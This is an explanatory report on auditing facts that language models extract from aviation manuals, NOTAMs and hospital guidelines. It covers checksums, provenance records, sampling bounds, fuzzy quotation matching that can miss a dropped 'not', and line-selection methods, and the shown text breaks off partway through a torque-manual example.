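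Aviation usually uses the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which works similarly. It applies a special form of division, which computers perform quickly, to the binary digits of a whole message. A 16-bit CRC has 65,536 possible values, so it misses random damage in about one case in 65,536. The chance of a miss is about 6 in 10⁸ for 24 bits and about 2 in 10¹⁰ for 32 bits. All three chances are at least 40 times smaller than the 2004 integrity levels for their respective classes.

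A CRC protects only against accidental changes, because anyone who alters the data on purpose can compute a new code to match. A hash function produces a longer code, often 256 bits, and is designed so that nobody can find a second file with the same code. PANS-AIM now recommends cryptographic methods, including hash functions and digital certificates. A forger could replace both a file and its hash, so a certificate helps to show who issued the file.

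In the torque example, the publisher can issue a hash with the manual, and a matching hash proves that the model read the right file. A second checksum can prove that the database entry reached the mechanic's tablet unchanged. Between these two checks, the model turned "Do not exceed 45 Nm" into "Maximum torque: 45 Nm". Comparing checksums of the sentence and the entry can't show whether the model read the sentence correctly, because the wording differs even when the reading is right. If the model had entered 45 Nm as the target torque, both checks would still have passed.

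ICAO defines origination as creating the value of new data or modifying an existing value. By that definition, a model that fills in a database entry originates data, so its output needs the checks that aviation applies to a new measurement. PANS-AIM suggests comparing the data with an independent source, the output with the input, and the results of separate systems with each other. For critical data, it mentions a test in use, such as a check flight. Annex 15 also requires precautions where automation could alter data, and warns of "unexpected systems behaviours".

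### A full record for the torque limit

ICAO's minimum record covers who acted, what they did and when. For an extracted fact, an auditor also needs to know what went into each step and what came out. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published PROV, a general vocabulary for this. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a sentence. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

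Here is an invented record for the maximum torque, with the hashes shortened:

| Item | PROV term | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Entity | Maintenance manual, edition 7, valid from 1 March 2026 |
| File hash | Property of the document | 3b7e…91c4 |
| Quoted span | Entity | Page 112, line 5: "Do not exceed 45 Nm." |
| Prompt | Entity | Torque prompt, version 12, hash 77d0…e2a5 |
| Extraction | Activity | 14 September 2026, 10:32 UTC |
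| Model | Agent | Open-weight model, file hash a04d…6f18, temperature 0, with server software and chip type |
| Draft entry | Entity | Bolts, maximum torque, 45 Nm |
| Review | Activity | 15 September 2026; reviewer read the whole of page 112 |
| Reviewer | Agent | A. Larsen, maintenance engineer |
| Approved entry | Entity | Bolts, maximum torque, 45 Nm, approved |

PROV links these items with a small set of relations. The extraction used the quoted span and the prompt and generated the draft entry. The review used the draft and the page and generated the approved entry. The draft and the approved entry are separate entities because overwriting the draft would erase what the model produced. If Larsen had corrected 54 Nm to 45 Nm, the draft would still contain the model's error, and the company could count such errors.

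In PROV, an agent can be software, but an auditor cannot hold a program accountable, so the record should also name the company for which the model acted.

A wrong entry can have a record as complete as a correct one's. Of the activities here, only the review bears on whether the source supports the entry, so it matters how the reviewer did it. "Read the whole of page 112" is more useful to an auditor than "approved", because it shows that the reviewer could have noticed a footnote on that page but not a correction elsewhere in the manual.

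### When edition 8 arrives

Aviation avoids confusion over editions by changing its most important data on fixed dates. Under the AIRAC system, changes to runways, routes, approach procedures and similar items take effect only on common dates 28 days apart. For changes taking effect on one such date, 24 December 2026, national services should send them out at least 42 days ahead, by 12 November, so that they reach users by 26 November. For major changes such as a new runway, ICAO recommends giving users 56 days' notice. Once in effect, the new data must normally stay unchanged for at least another 28 days.

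The advance notice gives database companies time to prepare, but it also means that two valid sets of data exist at once, one for now and one for later. ICAO therefore requires limits on the period for which data are effective. The torque database also needs start and end dates. If edition 8 arrives on 26 November and takes effect on 24 December, the mechanic must see edition 7's torque limit until then.

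When the new file arrives, its hash differs from the one in the record. The database adds edition 8 as a new entity, a revision of edition 7, and finds every entry that came from the old edition. A program can then compare the two texts:

| What the comparison finds | What happens in the database |
|---|---|
| The sentence is unchanged on page 112 | The entry gets a new record that cites edition 8, after a check for new notes that affect it |
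| The sentence has moved to page 114 | The same, with a new anchor |
| The limit is now 42 Nm | The 45 Nm entry gets an end date, and a new extraction and review produce its replacement |
| The sentence is gone | The entry gets an end date, and a reviewer finds out why |
| A sentence is new | The model extracts it, although no old entry points to it |

An unchanged sentence still needs a check because a note elsewhere can override it, like the restatement note on page 2 of the fund document that Zhang and colleagues generated. The last row helps catch omissions, because a program that only rechecked existing entries would miss a new limit. ICAO requires publishers to identify new and revised information, for example with a black line in the margin, which gives an extraction system a list of passages to process.

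Saving a manual again can change hidden details in the file, and therefore its hash, even when the text stays the same. The new hash then triggers an unnecessary comparison, which takes only some computing time.

The old entry stays in the database so that, if a mechanic tightened a bolt to 44 Nm in October, an investigator can see that this was within the limit at the time. Aviation's rules for notices to pilots, called NOTAMs, also make the history traceable. A notice that replaces another must give the old notice's number, and it may replace only one.

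### How many facts an auditor would have to check

The chance that a 32-bit checksum misses random damage can be calculated, but how often a language model misreads manuals can only be measured by checking its output.

The arithmetic behind the 299 test runs of a drug specification works here too. If an auditor checks n facts chosen at random and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate p, at 95% confidence, is the value that gives such a result a 5% chance:

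(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Facts to check without finding an error | Time at two minutes per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 million hours |

The second row would take one person about six years of full-time work. If one error turns up in n facts, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would then take about 474,000 facts.

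Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the auditor never misses an error and the errors are independent. A person who checks 300,000 entries will surely miss one. If a model misreads one table layout, it may get every limit in that layout wrong, so 300,000 facts from ten manuals provide much less evidence than the same number from a thousand. The count must also restart whenever the model or prompt changes, and it doesn't cover facts that the model omits.

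Sampling may be unnecessary for a single manual. If the manual contains 5,000 limits, a reviewer can compare all of them with the text in about 170 hours. The company then needs to know only how many errors its reviewers miss, not the model's error rate.

### Language models and notices to pilots

NOTAMs are a good test of extraction in aviation. Authorities issue more than a million a year to announce changes such as closed runways, broken lights and restricted airspace. They write them in a compressed style full of abbreviations. A notice for Denver reads "DEN RWY 17L/35R CLSD". The extraction should produce two entries, one for each direction of the runway, both closed for take-off and landing.

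For *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,000 notices from 2024, averaging 39 words each. Two flight dispatchers independently wrote the correct answers, and a third resolved their disagreements. The models had to extract information about lights, areas, runways and taxiways. An answer counted as correct only if the format and every field matched exactly.

| System | Notices with everything correct, averaged over the four tasks |
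|---|---|
| Pattern-matching rules | 42.5% |
| Small open-weight model, before tuning | 45.8% |
| The same model, after tuning | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% |

To tune the small model, Liu and colleagues ran it repeatedly on training notices, then trained it to prefer the correct answers over its own wrong ones. The finished system also rewords each notice in five ways and takes the most common answer. Without this step, accuracy falls by 4.1 points. On runway notices, the tuned model scored 83.6%, compared with 79.2% for the larger DeepSeek-R1 and 77.0% for GPT-4o, which is also larger.

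*Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured F1 for individual fields in a second dataset of 12,347 notices. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five worked examples, scoring 96.3 on landing aids, 91.7 on ground facilities, 84.3 on flight hazards, 84.2 on runways and taxiways, and 77.4 on airspace. The examples helped most with flight hazards, where it scored 66.2 without them.

*Knots* also tests the extraction of facts outside the planned fields, such as snow on a runway. An expert marked such facts in 500 notices. A single prompt to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, found 83% of them with a precision of 89%. A chain of prompts that searched for, added and checked candidates raised recall to 96% but lowered precision to 84%. A further round, with a prompt to challenge proposed changes to the list, removed most of the false candidates and a few true ones, bringing recall to 93% and precision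 to 92%.

DeepSeek-R1 got 17.2% of notices wrong, which is 172 times the 2004 integrity level for routine data and about 17 million times the level for critical data.

The comparison is unfair to the models in several ways. The integrity levels concern values that someone has already recorded and only needs to pass on. The NOTAM tests require inference. One notice announces that Choiseul Bay airport is closed to all operations. The correct answer includes the closure of runway 07R, which the notice doesn't name, so a system has to look up the airport's runways in a separate table. A system that reports only the closed airport has read the notice correctly and still fails. (ICAO wants every notice to be clear without another document, but that rule assumes a reader who knows that a closed airport has closed runways.)

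Scoring whole notices also makes the error rate look higher than it is for single facts. The runway task has five fields per entry. If a model gets each field right 96.5% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right about 84% of the time, close to the best result on runways. An error rate of 3.5% per field is still 35 times the old routine level. The score also counts a harmless formatting mistake the same as an error that could send an aircraft to a closed runway.

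The answer key may also contain errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly accurate labels are hard to produce for NOTAMs. If one label in a hundred is wrong, a perfect system would score 99%, and no test on that dataset could show an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The instructions for the runway task tell the model to avoid assumptions, but also to assume that a closure affects both take-off and landing if the notice doesn't specify. They also count a partial closure as a full one, which is cautious but departs from the text.

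Both studies date from November 2025, and the strongest models today are much better than the ones they tested. Neither study gives an error rate for a dispatcher working alone, which would be a fairer standard than one in 100 million.

The tests are easy in one respect, because a NOTAM deals with one subject and usually fits in a few lines, while a maintenance manual spreads conditions and exceptions over many pages. If a model misreads one short notice in six, there is little reason to trust its reading of a manual without review.

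Aviation is also working on a way to avoid extracting facts from written notices. SWIM Registry's *Quality Of Data* describes a service that supplies notices as coded data, built from a fixed set of event types. If the airport enters "runway 17L, closed" in the proper fields, no model has to interpret a sentence, and a checksum can detect later changes to the data.

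## An airport operations manual: anchoring each extracted fact to a sentence

Coded data works well for reporting a closed runway, but many airport procedures exist only as prose. Teo, Sam and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automated Knowledge Engineering and Process Mapping for Total Airport Management*, used a language model to extract about 450 facts from 16 pages of such prose. A search program then anchored each fact, right or wrong, to a sentence. About 97% of the facts were right.

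The pages come from a manual on Airport Collaborative Decision-Making (A-CDM) by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. In A-CDM, airlines, air traffic control and ground handlers share data as a flight passes 16 milestones, such as the start of its final approach. Teo and colleagues, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wanted to extract the order of the steps and who is responsible for each. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, through LangExtract, an open-source extraction library by Google engineers. LangExtract maps every extracted item to exact character positions in the text, a feature called source grounding that *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) lists first.

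### From a paragraph to a triple

Teo and colleagues began with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations that can hold between them. Their ontology builds on NASA's ontology for air traffic management and on earlier process maps of Singapore's Changi Airport. The extraction used only two relations. "hasNext" links a step to the one that follows it, and "hasStakeholder" links a step to the party responsible. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Flight enters Final Approach, hasNext, ATC detects flight on radar", where ATC is air traffic control.

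The prompt contains instructions and worked examples. Teo and colleagues took the examples from a single milestone in the manual, and LangExtract derives an output format from them. With Gemini models, it can also enforce the format during generation by ruling out tokens that would break it. This keeps the output correctly structured but does not affect whether the extracted facts are true.

The ontology helps in a similar way. It gives the model a fixed vocabulary, and a program could use it to reject a triple in which a ground handler "hasNext" boarding, because a ground handler is not a step. But a triple that puts boarding before cleaning fits the ontology even if the manual requires the opposite order. Teo and colleagues cite KnowPrompt, an earlier method that raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.1%, as evidence that such structures improve accuracy. Their own experiment doesn't isolate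 the ontology's contribution, because both of its settings used one.

The scheme's two relations also can't record details such as deadlines, exceptions or torque limits. In the study's sample output, the model turned a sentence saying that the timing depends on local parameters into a step called "Local parameters defined for timing", with ATC as the responsible party. The answer key covers only order and responsibility, so a missing deadline would not count as an omission.

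LangExtract normally splits a document into pieces of up to 1,000 characters by default, preferably at a line break or the end of a sentence, and sends each piece to the model with the same instructions and examples. Users can request several passes over the text to find more facts. However, the library drops any fact from a later pass if its quotation overlaps one from an earlier pass, so a second pass cannot add a missed "hasStakeholder" triple if its quotation overlaps one that has already produced a "hasNext" triple.

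A larger omission can occur when LangExtract cannot parse the model's output for a piece of the document. Since version 1.2.0, the library skips such a piece by default so that one failure doesn't stop the whole document, according to NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.2.0*. Every fact in that piece is then missing from the database, and the remaining entries look normal.

### How the library finds the quotation

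For each triple, the model also returns a quotation from the text. It doesn't have to give the quotation's location, because ordinary code searches for it afterwards. For this search, Teo and colleagues name Python's text.find(), which looks for an identical string, and SequenceMatcher from the difflib module, which measures how similar two sequences are.

LangExtract has since changed its method. Version 1.3.0 replaced the difflib fuzzy matcher with a faster one, as NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.3.0* records. The new matcher looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A guide to a version of the library in another programming language, LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, sets out the rules of version 1.6.0, which it mirrors:

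| Result | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Exact | All the quotation's words in an unbroken run, ignoring capitals |
| Lesser | Only the opening words of the quotation |
| Fuzzy | At least 75% of the quotation's words in the right order, making up at least a third of the stretch of text they span |
| Not found | Nothing that meets these rules |

The search tries these in the order the table lists them. The fuzzy stage also matches simple plurals with their singulars, such as "bolts" with "bolt".

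If the search finds nothing, the library keeps the entry and leaves its position empty. PyPI's *LangExtract*, the library's documentation page, tells users to filter such entries out themselves, which takes one line of code. *LangExtract Usage*, a guide for programmers, lists paraphrase, a failed match and hallucination as common causes of an empty position. The filter therefore deletes some correct facts along with the invented ones.

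The same filter guards against the model copying a fact from the worked examples instead of the input. The search normally exposes this error because the example's text isn't in the document. In the airport study, however, the examples came from the manual itself. A model reading the whole manual could therefore copy an example, and the copy would match the text exactly and count as a correct answer.

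### A missing "not"

Fuzzy matching can find a correct fact that an exact search would miss because the model straightened a curly apostrophe or dropped a comma. But similar wording does not reliably indicate similar meaning.

SequenceMatcher finds the longest run that two strings share, repeats the search on either side of it, and adds up the lengths. If M is the total number of matching characters and T is the number of characters in both strings together, then

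similarity = 2M ÷ T

Suppose a manual contains "shall not exceed 40 Nm" and the model quotes it as "shall exceed 40 Nm". Counting spaces, the strings have 22 and 18 characters, and all 18 characters of the shorter one match. The similarity is 2 × 18 ÷ 40, or 0.90, although the meaning is reversed. Comparing words instead of characters gives 2 × 4 ÷ 9, or 0.89.

The newer rule does no better. Here are four versions of the quotation, with the result that the fuzzy rule would give:

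| Model's version | Meaning | Character similarity | Words found in order | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shall not exceed 40 Nm" | Same | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| "shall exceed 40 Nm" | Reversed | 0.90 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| "shall not exceed 45 Nm" | Wrong limit | 0.95 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| "must stay at or below 40 Nm" | Same | 0.41 | 2 of 7 | No |

Both dangerous versions pass, and the harmless paraphrase fails. Demanding that all the words match, instead of 75%, would block the wrong limit but not the missing "not", because every word that the model did write is in the manual. (The "lesser" stage might catch that version first, since its opening word matches, and anchor it to the single word "shall".)

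A designer can turn off fuzzy matching for limits and prohibitions and have a person review any that lack an exact match. It also helps to show the reviewer the manual's own words at the anchor instead of the model's quotation, so that the reviewer can see a "not" that the quotation left out. A hospital project avoided searching for a match by having its model select line numbers.

These measures protect the quotation. The triple beside it can still be wrong.

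### Page by page or all at once

Teo and colleagues ran the extraction twice, once a page at a time and once on all 16 pages together. They then compared every triple with an answer key they had made by hand.

| | Page by page | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triples | 440 | 442 |
| False triples | 18 | 15 |
| Omitted triples | 13 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| Recall | 0.971 | 0.982 |
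| F1 | 0.966 | 0.975 |

These are good results for a cheap model, but they still mean about one false triple per page and one omission every two pages. At the same rates, the model would produce roughly 470 false triples and 250 omissions on a 500-page manual.

Teo and colleagues report that most omissions came from passages that describe the effect of a procedure before the procedure itself. For example, the entry for final approach covers the update of the estimated landing time under "Effect", and only later, under "Procedures", explains how the partners begin to revise the time at which the aircraft should be ready to leave its stand. A model that sees little of the surrounding text can put such events in the wrong order. Related steps usually lie within three pages of each other, so Teo and colleagues conclude that reading the whole document helps, which they present as contrary to earlier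 findings that models get worse with long inputs.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The text is about 10,000 tokens long, less than a third the length of the shorter test in which Roig measured invented answers, so it provides little evidence about long inputs. The difference between the two runs is also small. If each of the 21 omissions had been equally likely to fall in either run, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 8 would happen nearly 40% of the time.

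The two runs may not have differed in the way the study describes. Teo and colleagues report that they left all parameters at their default values, except that they allowed only one request at a time. The default limit is 1,000 characters per piece. If that limit applied, the library cut a typical page into about three pieces and the "whole document" into about 40, and the model never saw the manual in one pass. They may have raised the limit for the whole-document run without listing the change. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Darryl Teo's code repository of the same title includes only the script for the page-level run.

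Correct and omitted triples should add up to the number of facts in the answer key, which should be the same for both runs, but the totals are 453 and 450. Duplicates could explain the difference, for example if the page-level run extracted a fact twice and both copies counted as correct. The discrepancy hardly affects the scores, but three triples matter somewhat when the runs differ by only five omissions.

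### False triples with real anchors

Teo and colleagues also sorted the triples by how well their quotations matched the text. The false rates below follow from their counts.

| Match | Page by page: correct, false | False rate | Whole document: correct, false | False rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 138, 4 | 2.8% | 149, 3 | 2.0% |
| Fuzzy | 273, 14 | 4.9% | 276, 12 | 4.2% |
| Lesser | 22, 0 | 0% | 17, 0 | 0% |

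All 15 false triples in the whole-document run were matched to a position in the text, three of them exactly, so LangExtract's filter for entries without a position would not have removed any of them.

In both runs, fuzzy matches were false about twice as often as exact ones. Teo and colleagues take this as a sign that triples without a verbatim match are more likely to be hallucinated. That is plausible, but 15 errors are too few to establish it. If the type of match made no difference, there would still be about an 18% chance of three or fewer of the 15 errors falling among the 152 exact matches.

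The library may also label a quotation "fuzzy" when it matches the text exactly. In the study's sample output, what looks like the same quotation, beginning "Definition The flight enters the Final Approach phase", is an exact match for one triple and a fuzzy match for another. This is probably because earlier versions of the library looked for exact matches by comparing all the quotations with the text in a single ordered pass. If the model quoted a sentence again for another triple, that pass could miss the repeat and leave it for fuzzy matching, even if every letter was right. Newer versions check each unmatched quotation separately for an exact match before they try fuzzy matching.

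None of the 17 triples with "lesser" matches was false, but that isn't reassuring either, because the true rate of false triples among such matches could be as high as 16%. The search code assigns partial matches after the model has finished, which contradicts Teo and colleagues' suggestion that the model needs high confidence to assign one.

Using the match type to decide what to check saves little work. A reviewer who read only the fuzzy triples would check 63% of the output to find 80% of the errors, and would miss the three false triples with exact quotations.

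The page-level figures also contain a discrepancy. The correct triples in the three rows add up to 433, compared with 440 in the main results. This may be a counting error. Or the search may have found no match for seven correct triples, in which case the study's statement that it mapped every triple to its source sentence would be wrong for that run.

### "Absolute traceability"

Teo and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "ensures absolute traceability and verifiability". They contrast it with aviation chatbots that answer accurately but can't show where their answers came from. They count an anchor as successful if the triple appears verbatim in the source text or follows directly from it, and they report success for every triple.

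That is hard to reconcile with the 15 triples counted as false. If they follow from the text, they are true facts missing from the answer key, and the real precision is higher than reported. If they are wrong, they don't follow from the text, and their anchors fail the study's own test. The published counts don't show which is the case. The search did find a passage resembling each quotation, whether the triple was counted as true or false.

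The sample output shows how a passage can be real and relevant without supporting the triple. These three entries come from the final-approach milestone:

| Step | Responsible party | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| ELDT updated to determine new TOBT | ACISP | "Effect Update of the ELDT to determine a new TOBT." |
| Positioning parking marshal | AO/GH | "such as positioning a parking marshal" |
| Initiating ground handling services | AO/GH | "and ground handling services." |

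ELDT is the estimated landing time, and TOBT is the target time for leaving the stand. ACISP is the platform the partners use to share their data, and AO/GH means the aircraft operator or ground handler. The party in the middle column isn't named in any of the three quotations. The last two seem to continue a sentence about "many partners" moving their resources, but the party isn't named in that sentence either.

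The assignments may still be correct. The manual may name the party elsewhere in the entry, or the model may have filled it in from general knowledge of airports. But an auditor can't confirm who is responsible from the quoted words alone, and would have to read the rest of the entry. For an audit, the anchor should lead to the words that establish the relation, and a fact that depends on two passages needs two anchors.

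LangExtract lets the model add information from general knowledge if the prompt encourages it. LangExtract's PyPI page uses an example sentence in which Lady Juliet gazes at the stars. A user could have the model add that she is a daughter of the Capulet family. The anchor would point to "Lady Juliet" and the addition would be true, but it would come from the model's knowledge of Shakespeare. LangExtract's guide to anchors therefore calls such added attributes "untrusted".

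The order of steps can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "Passengers may board once the cleaners have left the cabin." A model could quote it perfectly and still return "Boarding, hasNext, Cleaning", which reverses the steps. Comparing the quotation with the manual cannot catch this error, because the two are identical, so someone has to compare the quotation with the triple.

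Anchors make that comparison much faster because the reviewer doesn't have to search the manual for each triple. At two minutes per triple, checking all 457 would take about 15 hours. The reviewer must also read the 16 pages to find the eight omissions.

An anchor can still lead to the wrong place if the manual repeats a sentence, because text.find() returns only the first match. If "Do not exceed 45 Nm" appears on page 112 for one set of bolts and on page 140 for another, the search would anchor both limits to page 112. The newer version of LangExtract assigns repeated quotations to successive places in the text, which works as long as the model lists them in order and doesn't skip one.

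### From triples to a diagram

Teo and colleagues wrote a program that turns the triples into a swimlane diagram, a flow chart with a separate lane for each responsible party. Each step is a box that links to its source sentence. The program uses the "hasStakeholder" triple to choose the box's lane and the "hasNext" triples to choose its position along the lane. It places steps with no predecessor first, then puts each later step one position after the furthest-along step that leads to it.

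A false triple can therefore misplace boxes whose content is correct. If a false "hasNext" makes boarding wait for a step that belongs much later, boarding and everything that depends on it move later in the chart. Each box still links to a real sentence in the manual, so a reader who checks boxes one at a time may find nothing wrong with most of them.

The diagram can also expose some errors. If the database contains both "Cleaning, hasNext, Boarding" and "Boarding, hasNext, Cleaning", the two steps form a loop. The program places a step only after all the steps before it, so it never properly places either of these. A designer could search for loops before drawing the diagram and send any found to a reviewer. This check would miss a reversed triple if the correct one is absent, because there would be no loop.

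### One manual and one answer key

Teo and colleagues wrote the answer key, took the prompt's examples from it and judged the model's output themselves. The repository lists each triple the model produced, with their verdict in a column headed "Good". In the study of notices to pilots, by contrast, flight dispatchers wrote the answer key.

The overlap between the examples and the key probably did little to raise the scores directly. The examples cover one milestone of 16, so perhaps 28 of the 450 facts. If the model got all 28 right, removing them from the count would lower precision in the whole-document run from 0.967 to 0.965 and recall from 0.982 to 0.981. The indirect effect could be larger. There are many reasonable ways to divide a procedure into steps, and examples from the key show the model how fine the steps should be and how to name them. Another expert might have combined "ATC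 detects flight on radar" and "Flight identified by SSR code" (the code that an aircraft's transponder sends) into one step, and some of the same triples would count as false against that expert's key.

A person who judges triples while looking at the model's answer may also be lenient. "Partners start moving resources" looks like a reasonable step once it is on the screen, even if nobody would have written it down beforehand. The test would be stronger if two people who had not seen the prompt marked the triples separately and the study reported how often they agreed.

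The experiment is harder to repeat than its description suggests. Teo and colleagues write that they fixed the number of parallel requests and left the other settings alone "to ensure reproducibility". Limiting parallel requests doesn't remove the causes of variation on a vendor's server, and the library's default settings have changed between versions. Google also retires Gemini models on set dates, according to PyPI. But the repository preserves the source PDF, the text file made from it and the extracted triples, so anyone can check the published triples without running the model again. The library's character positions refer to the text file, so their accuracy depends on the PDF conversion.

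The study's largest limitation is that it covers one short text with an unusually regular layout. The milestone entries use the same kind of labelled paragraphs, so one worked milestone can easily serve as a pattern for the rest. Most maintenance manuals are less uniform. To estimate an error rate for those, Teo and colleagues would need to run the unchanged prompt on a manual they did not use when writing it.

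## Hospital guidelines: letting the model choose lines and write nothing

The fuzzy matching used in the airport study could still give an anchor to a quotation that had dropped the word "not". *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid this with hospital guidelines. A program numbers the guideline's lines, the model returns the numbers of the lines that answer a doctor's question, and the program prints those lines. The model can't misquote a dose, because the doctor sees none of its own words. It can still pick the wrong line or leave one out.

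### From a question to a list of numbers

For each question, the model first picks a topic from a list of guidelines, then receives that guideline with numbered lines. An example prompt in the team's earlier study, *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), asks how to define a hypertensive emergency. Line 0 defines it as blood pressure above 180/120 with organ damage. Line 1 defines hypertensive urgency, which is severe high blood pressure without organ damage. Later lines cover symptoms and causes. The model should return "0", and the program then prints line 0. The number is also the anchor, so nobody has to search for the passage afterwards.

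Ive and colleagues compared line selection with three other methods:

- In copying, the model writes out the sentences that answer the question, word for word.
- In two-agent drafting, one model call answers from memory, like a junior doctor without the guideline at hand. A second call compares the draft with the guideline and copies out every sentence that supports, extends or corrects it. In one example, the draft suggested only an ultrasound scan of the heart for suspected pericarditis, and the second call added a chest X-ray and advice from cardiology.
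- In the safety-labelled method, the model copies the smallest sufficient set of sentences and labels each as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical to safety.

The prompts for all three require exact wording, but the model still generates the sentences token by token and could drop a word, which only line selection makes impossible. Ive and colleagues present line selection as an alternative to rewriting, but none of the methods they tested rewrites the guideline freely.

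They used three sets of questions:

| | UCLH | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the guidelines | A London hospital trust | A regional hospital trust, mostly cancer care | The UK's national guideline body |
| Questions | 96 | 50 | 500 |
| Average guideline length | 746 words | 3,153 words | 5,224 words |
| Author of the questions | Doctors | Doctors | GPT-4o-mini, with human review |
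| Reference answers | Lines chosen from the guideline | Doctors' own words | Passages from the guideline |

### Why line selection found more

Scoring was by words. Word recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the system's answer, and word precision is the share of the system's words that appear in the reference. These are the results on the UCLH guidelines with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own servers:

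| Method | Words per answer | Word recall | Word precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 45 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Line selection | 109 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Two-agent drafting | 118 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Safety-labelled | 45 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Line selection had the highest recall, with a statistically significant lead over copying, but it also printed more than twice as much text. Copying had the best F1 here and on both other sets of full guidelines. The abstract's statement that all approaches outperform copying is therefore wrong for F1, and it is also wrong for recall because the safety-labelled method scored lower than copying.

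Much of the gap may come from differences between the prompts. The study describes line selection as finding the minimal set of lines, but the published prompt asks for the "MAXIMUM number" of relevant lines and tells the model to include a line when in doubt, while the copying prompt asks for the minimum. A fair test would give both methods the same instruction.

A separate experiment shows how much such an instruction can matter. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only exact quotations. On the same passages, a prompt that encouraged broader selection raised the word recall of one model, Mistral Small, from 56% to 73% and lowered its precision from 40% to 34%.

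The UCLH reference answers also favour line selection, because doctors built them from guideline lines. A system that prints whole lines can match such an answer perfectly, while a correct answer in other words would lose points. Copying benefits too, but less if it takes only part of a line. On the Somerset guidelines, where doctors wrote the answers freely, line selection's lead over copying shrank from 11 points of recall to 4 and was no longer significant. The Somerset guidelines are also longer, which could explain some of the drop. When a search first narrowed each one to a few sections, the lead grew to 14 points.

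Another weakness of word scores is that they compare the answer with the reference, not with the guideline, so they don't show how often the copying model changed a sentence. The study leaves open whether this happens often enough for the guarantee that comes with line numbers to matter in practice.

### What the clinicians found

Three clinicians compared the UCLH answers with the original guidelines. They rated two methods, line selection and the safety-labelled one:

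| Rating | Line selection | Safety-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Irrelevant to the question (rated separately) | 4.2% | 6.2% |

The difference in major omissions, none against 16, is too large to be chance. Alarmingly, the method with "safety" in its name produced all 16. In an answer about treating pericarditis, it left out the drug that protects the stomach, the advice on side effects and the cardiology follow-up. The prompt asked the model to include safety-critical sentences but also to return the smallest set it could, and the model seems to have given priority to the second instruction. This matters to anyone who writes extraction prompts for a manual, because "be concise" is a natural thing to ask for.

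The clinicians found no omissions in 96 answers, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3%. The result is also hard to reconcile with the four irrelevant answers, which presumably omitted what the doctor needed. Each answer got only one completeness rating, so the clinicians may have recorded those four as additions.

The three raters had all co-authored the study, and one had helped to create the UCLH questions. Only 12 questions went to all three raters, who agreed on completeness for six and on relevance for three, although the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Nobody rated the copied answers, so there is no clinical evidence that line selection is safer than copying.

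Recall scores and clinical judgement can differ, as they did for the team's earlier system. *Clean & Clear* used line selection with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on six UCLH guidelines. In the automatic test, the system found every line in the reference answers, but doctors who used it found one major omission in 39 answers to set questions and another in 16 answers to their own questions. One likely reason is that the automatic test merged the results of five runs, while the doctors got a single run because the hospital's connection was slow.

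### The price on long guidelines

Line selection returns too much text when the guideline is long. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini's selections averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28, and word precision was 0.15. Copying produced 69 words. Line selection had higher recall than copying (0.94 versus 0.89), but the doctor had to read more than six times as much text.

Reading 441 words takes nearly two minutes at an ordinary speed. In the earlier study, doctors needed about 30 seconds to find an answer by hand in a short guideline. Finding one in a 5,000-word document takes longer, but a tool that returns a full page of text saves less work than one would expect from its recall, and a tired reader may skip the relevant line.

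Two-agent drafting did better than line selection on these documents with two of the three models. With Qwen3-235B, for example, its recall was 0.91 in 96 words, compared with 0.85 in 225 words for line selection. Ive and colleagues suggest that the draft shows the second call what to look for. It may also help that NICE guidelines are public, so the models may have learned them in training and drafted good answers from memory, which they could not do for a company's private maintenance manual. On the confidential Somerset guidelines, drafting still had the highest recall, 0.64, but its answers averaged 223 words and precision was 0.12.

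The other remedy is to search for relevant sections first and number only those. This cut the NICE text from about 5,000 words to about 835. It also lost content. The share of the reference answers' medical terms that line selection recovered fell from 0.94 to 0.72 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.91 to 0.73 with DeepSeek-V3. (The published word scores for this test are identical to those for full guidelines, probably by mistake, so only the medical terms are informative.)

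### What can go wrong when every word is right

Suppose the torque manual continues with a second kind of bolt, and a program numbers the lines:

3: STEEL BOLTS
4: Torque the bolts to 40 Nm.
5: Do not exceed 45 Nm.
6: ALUMINIUM BOLTS
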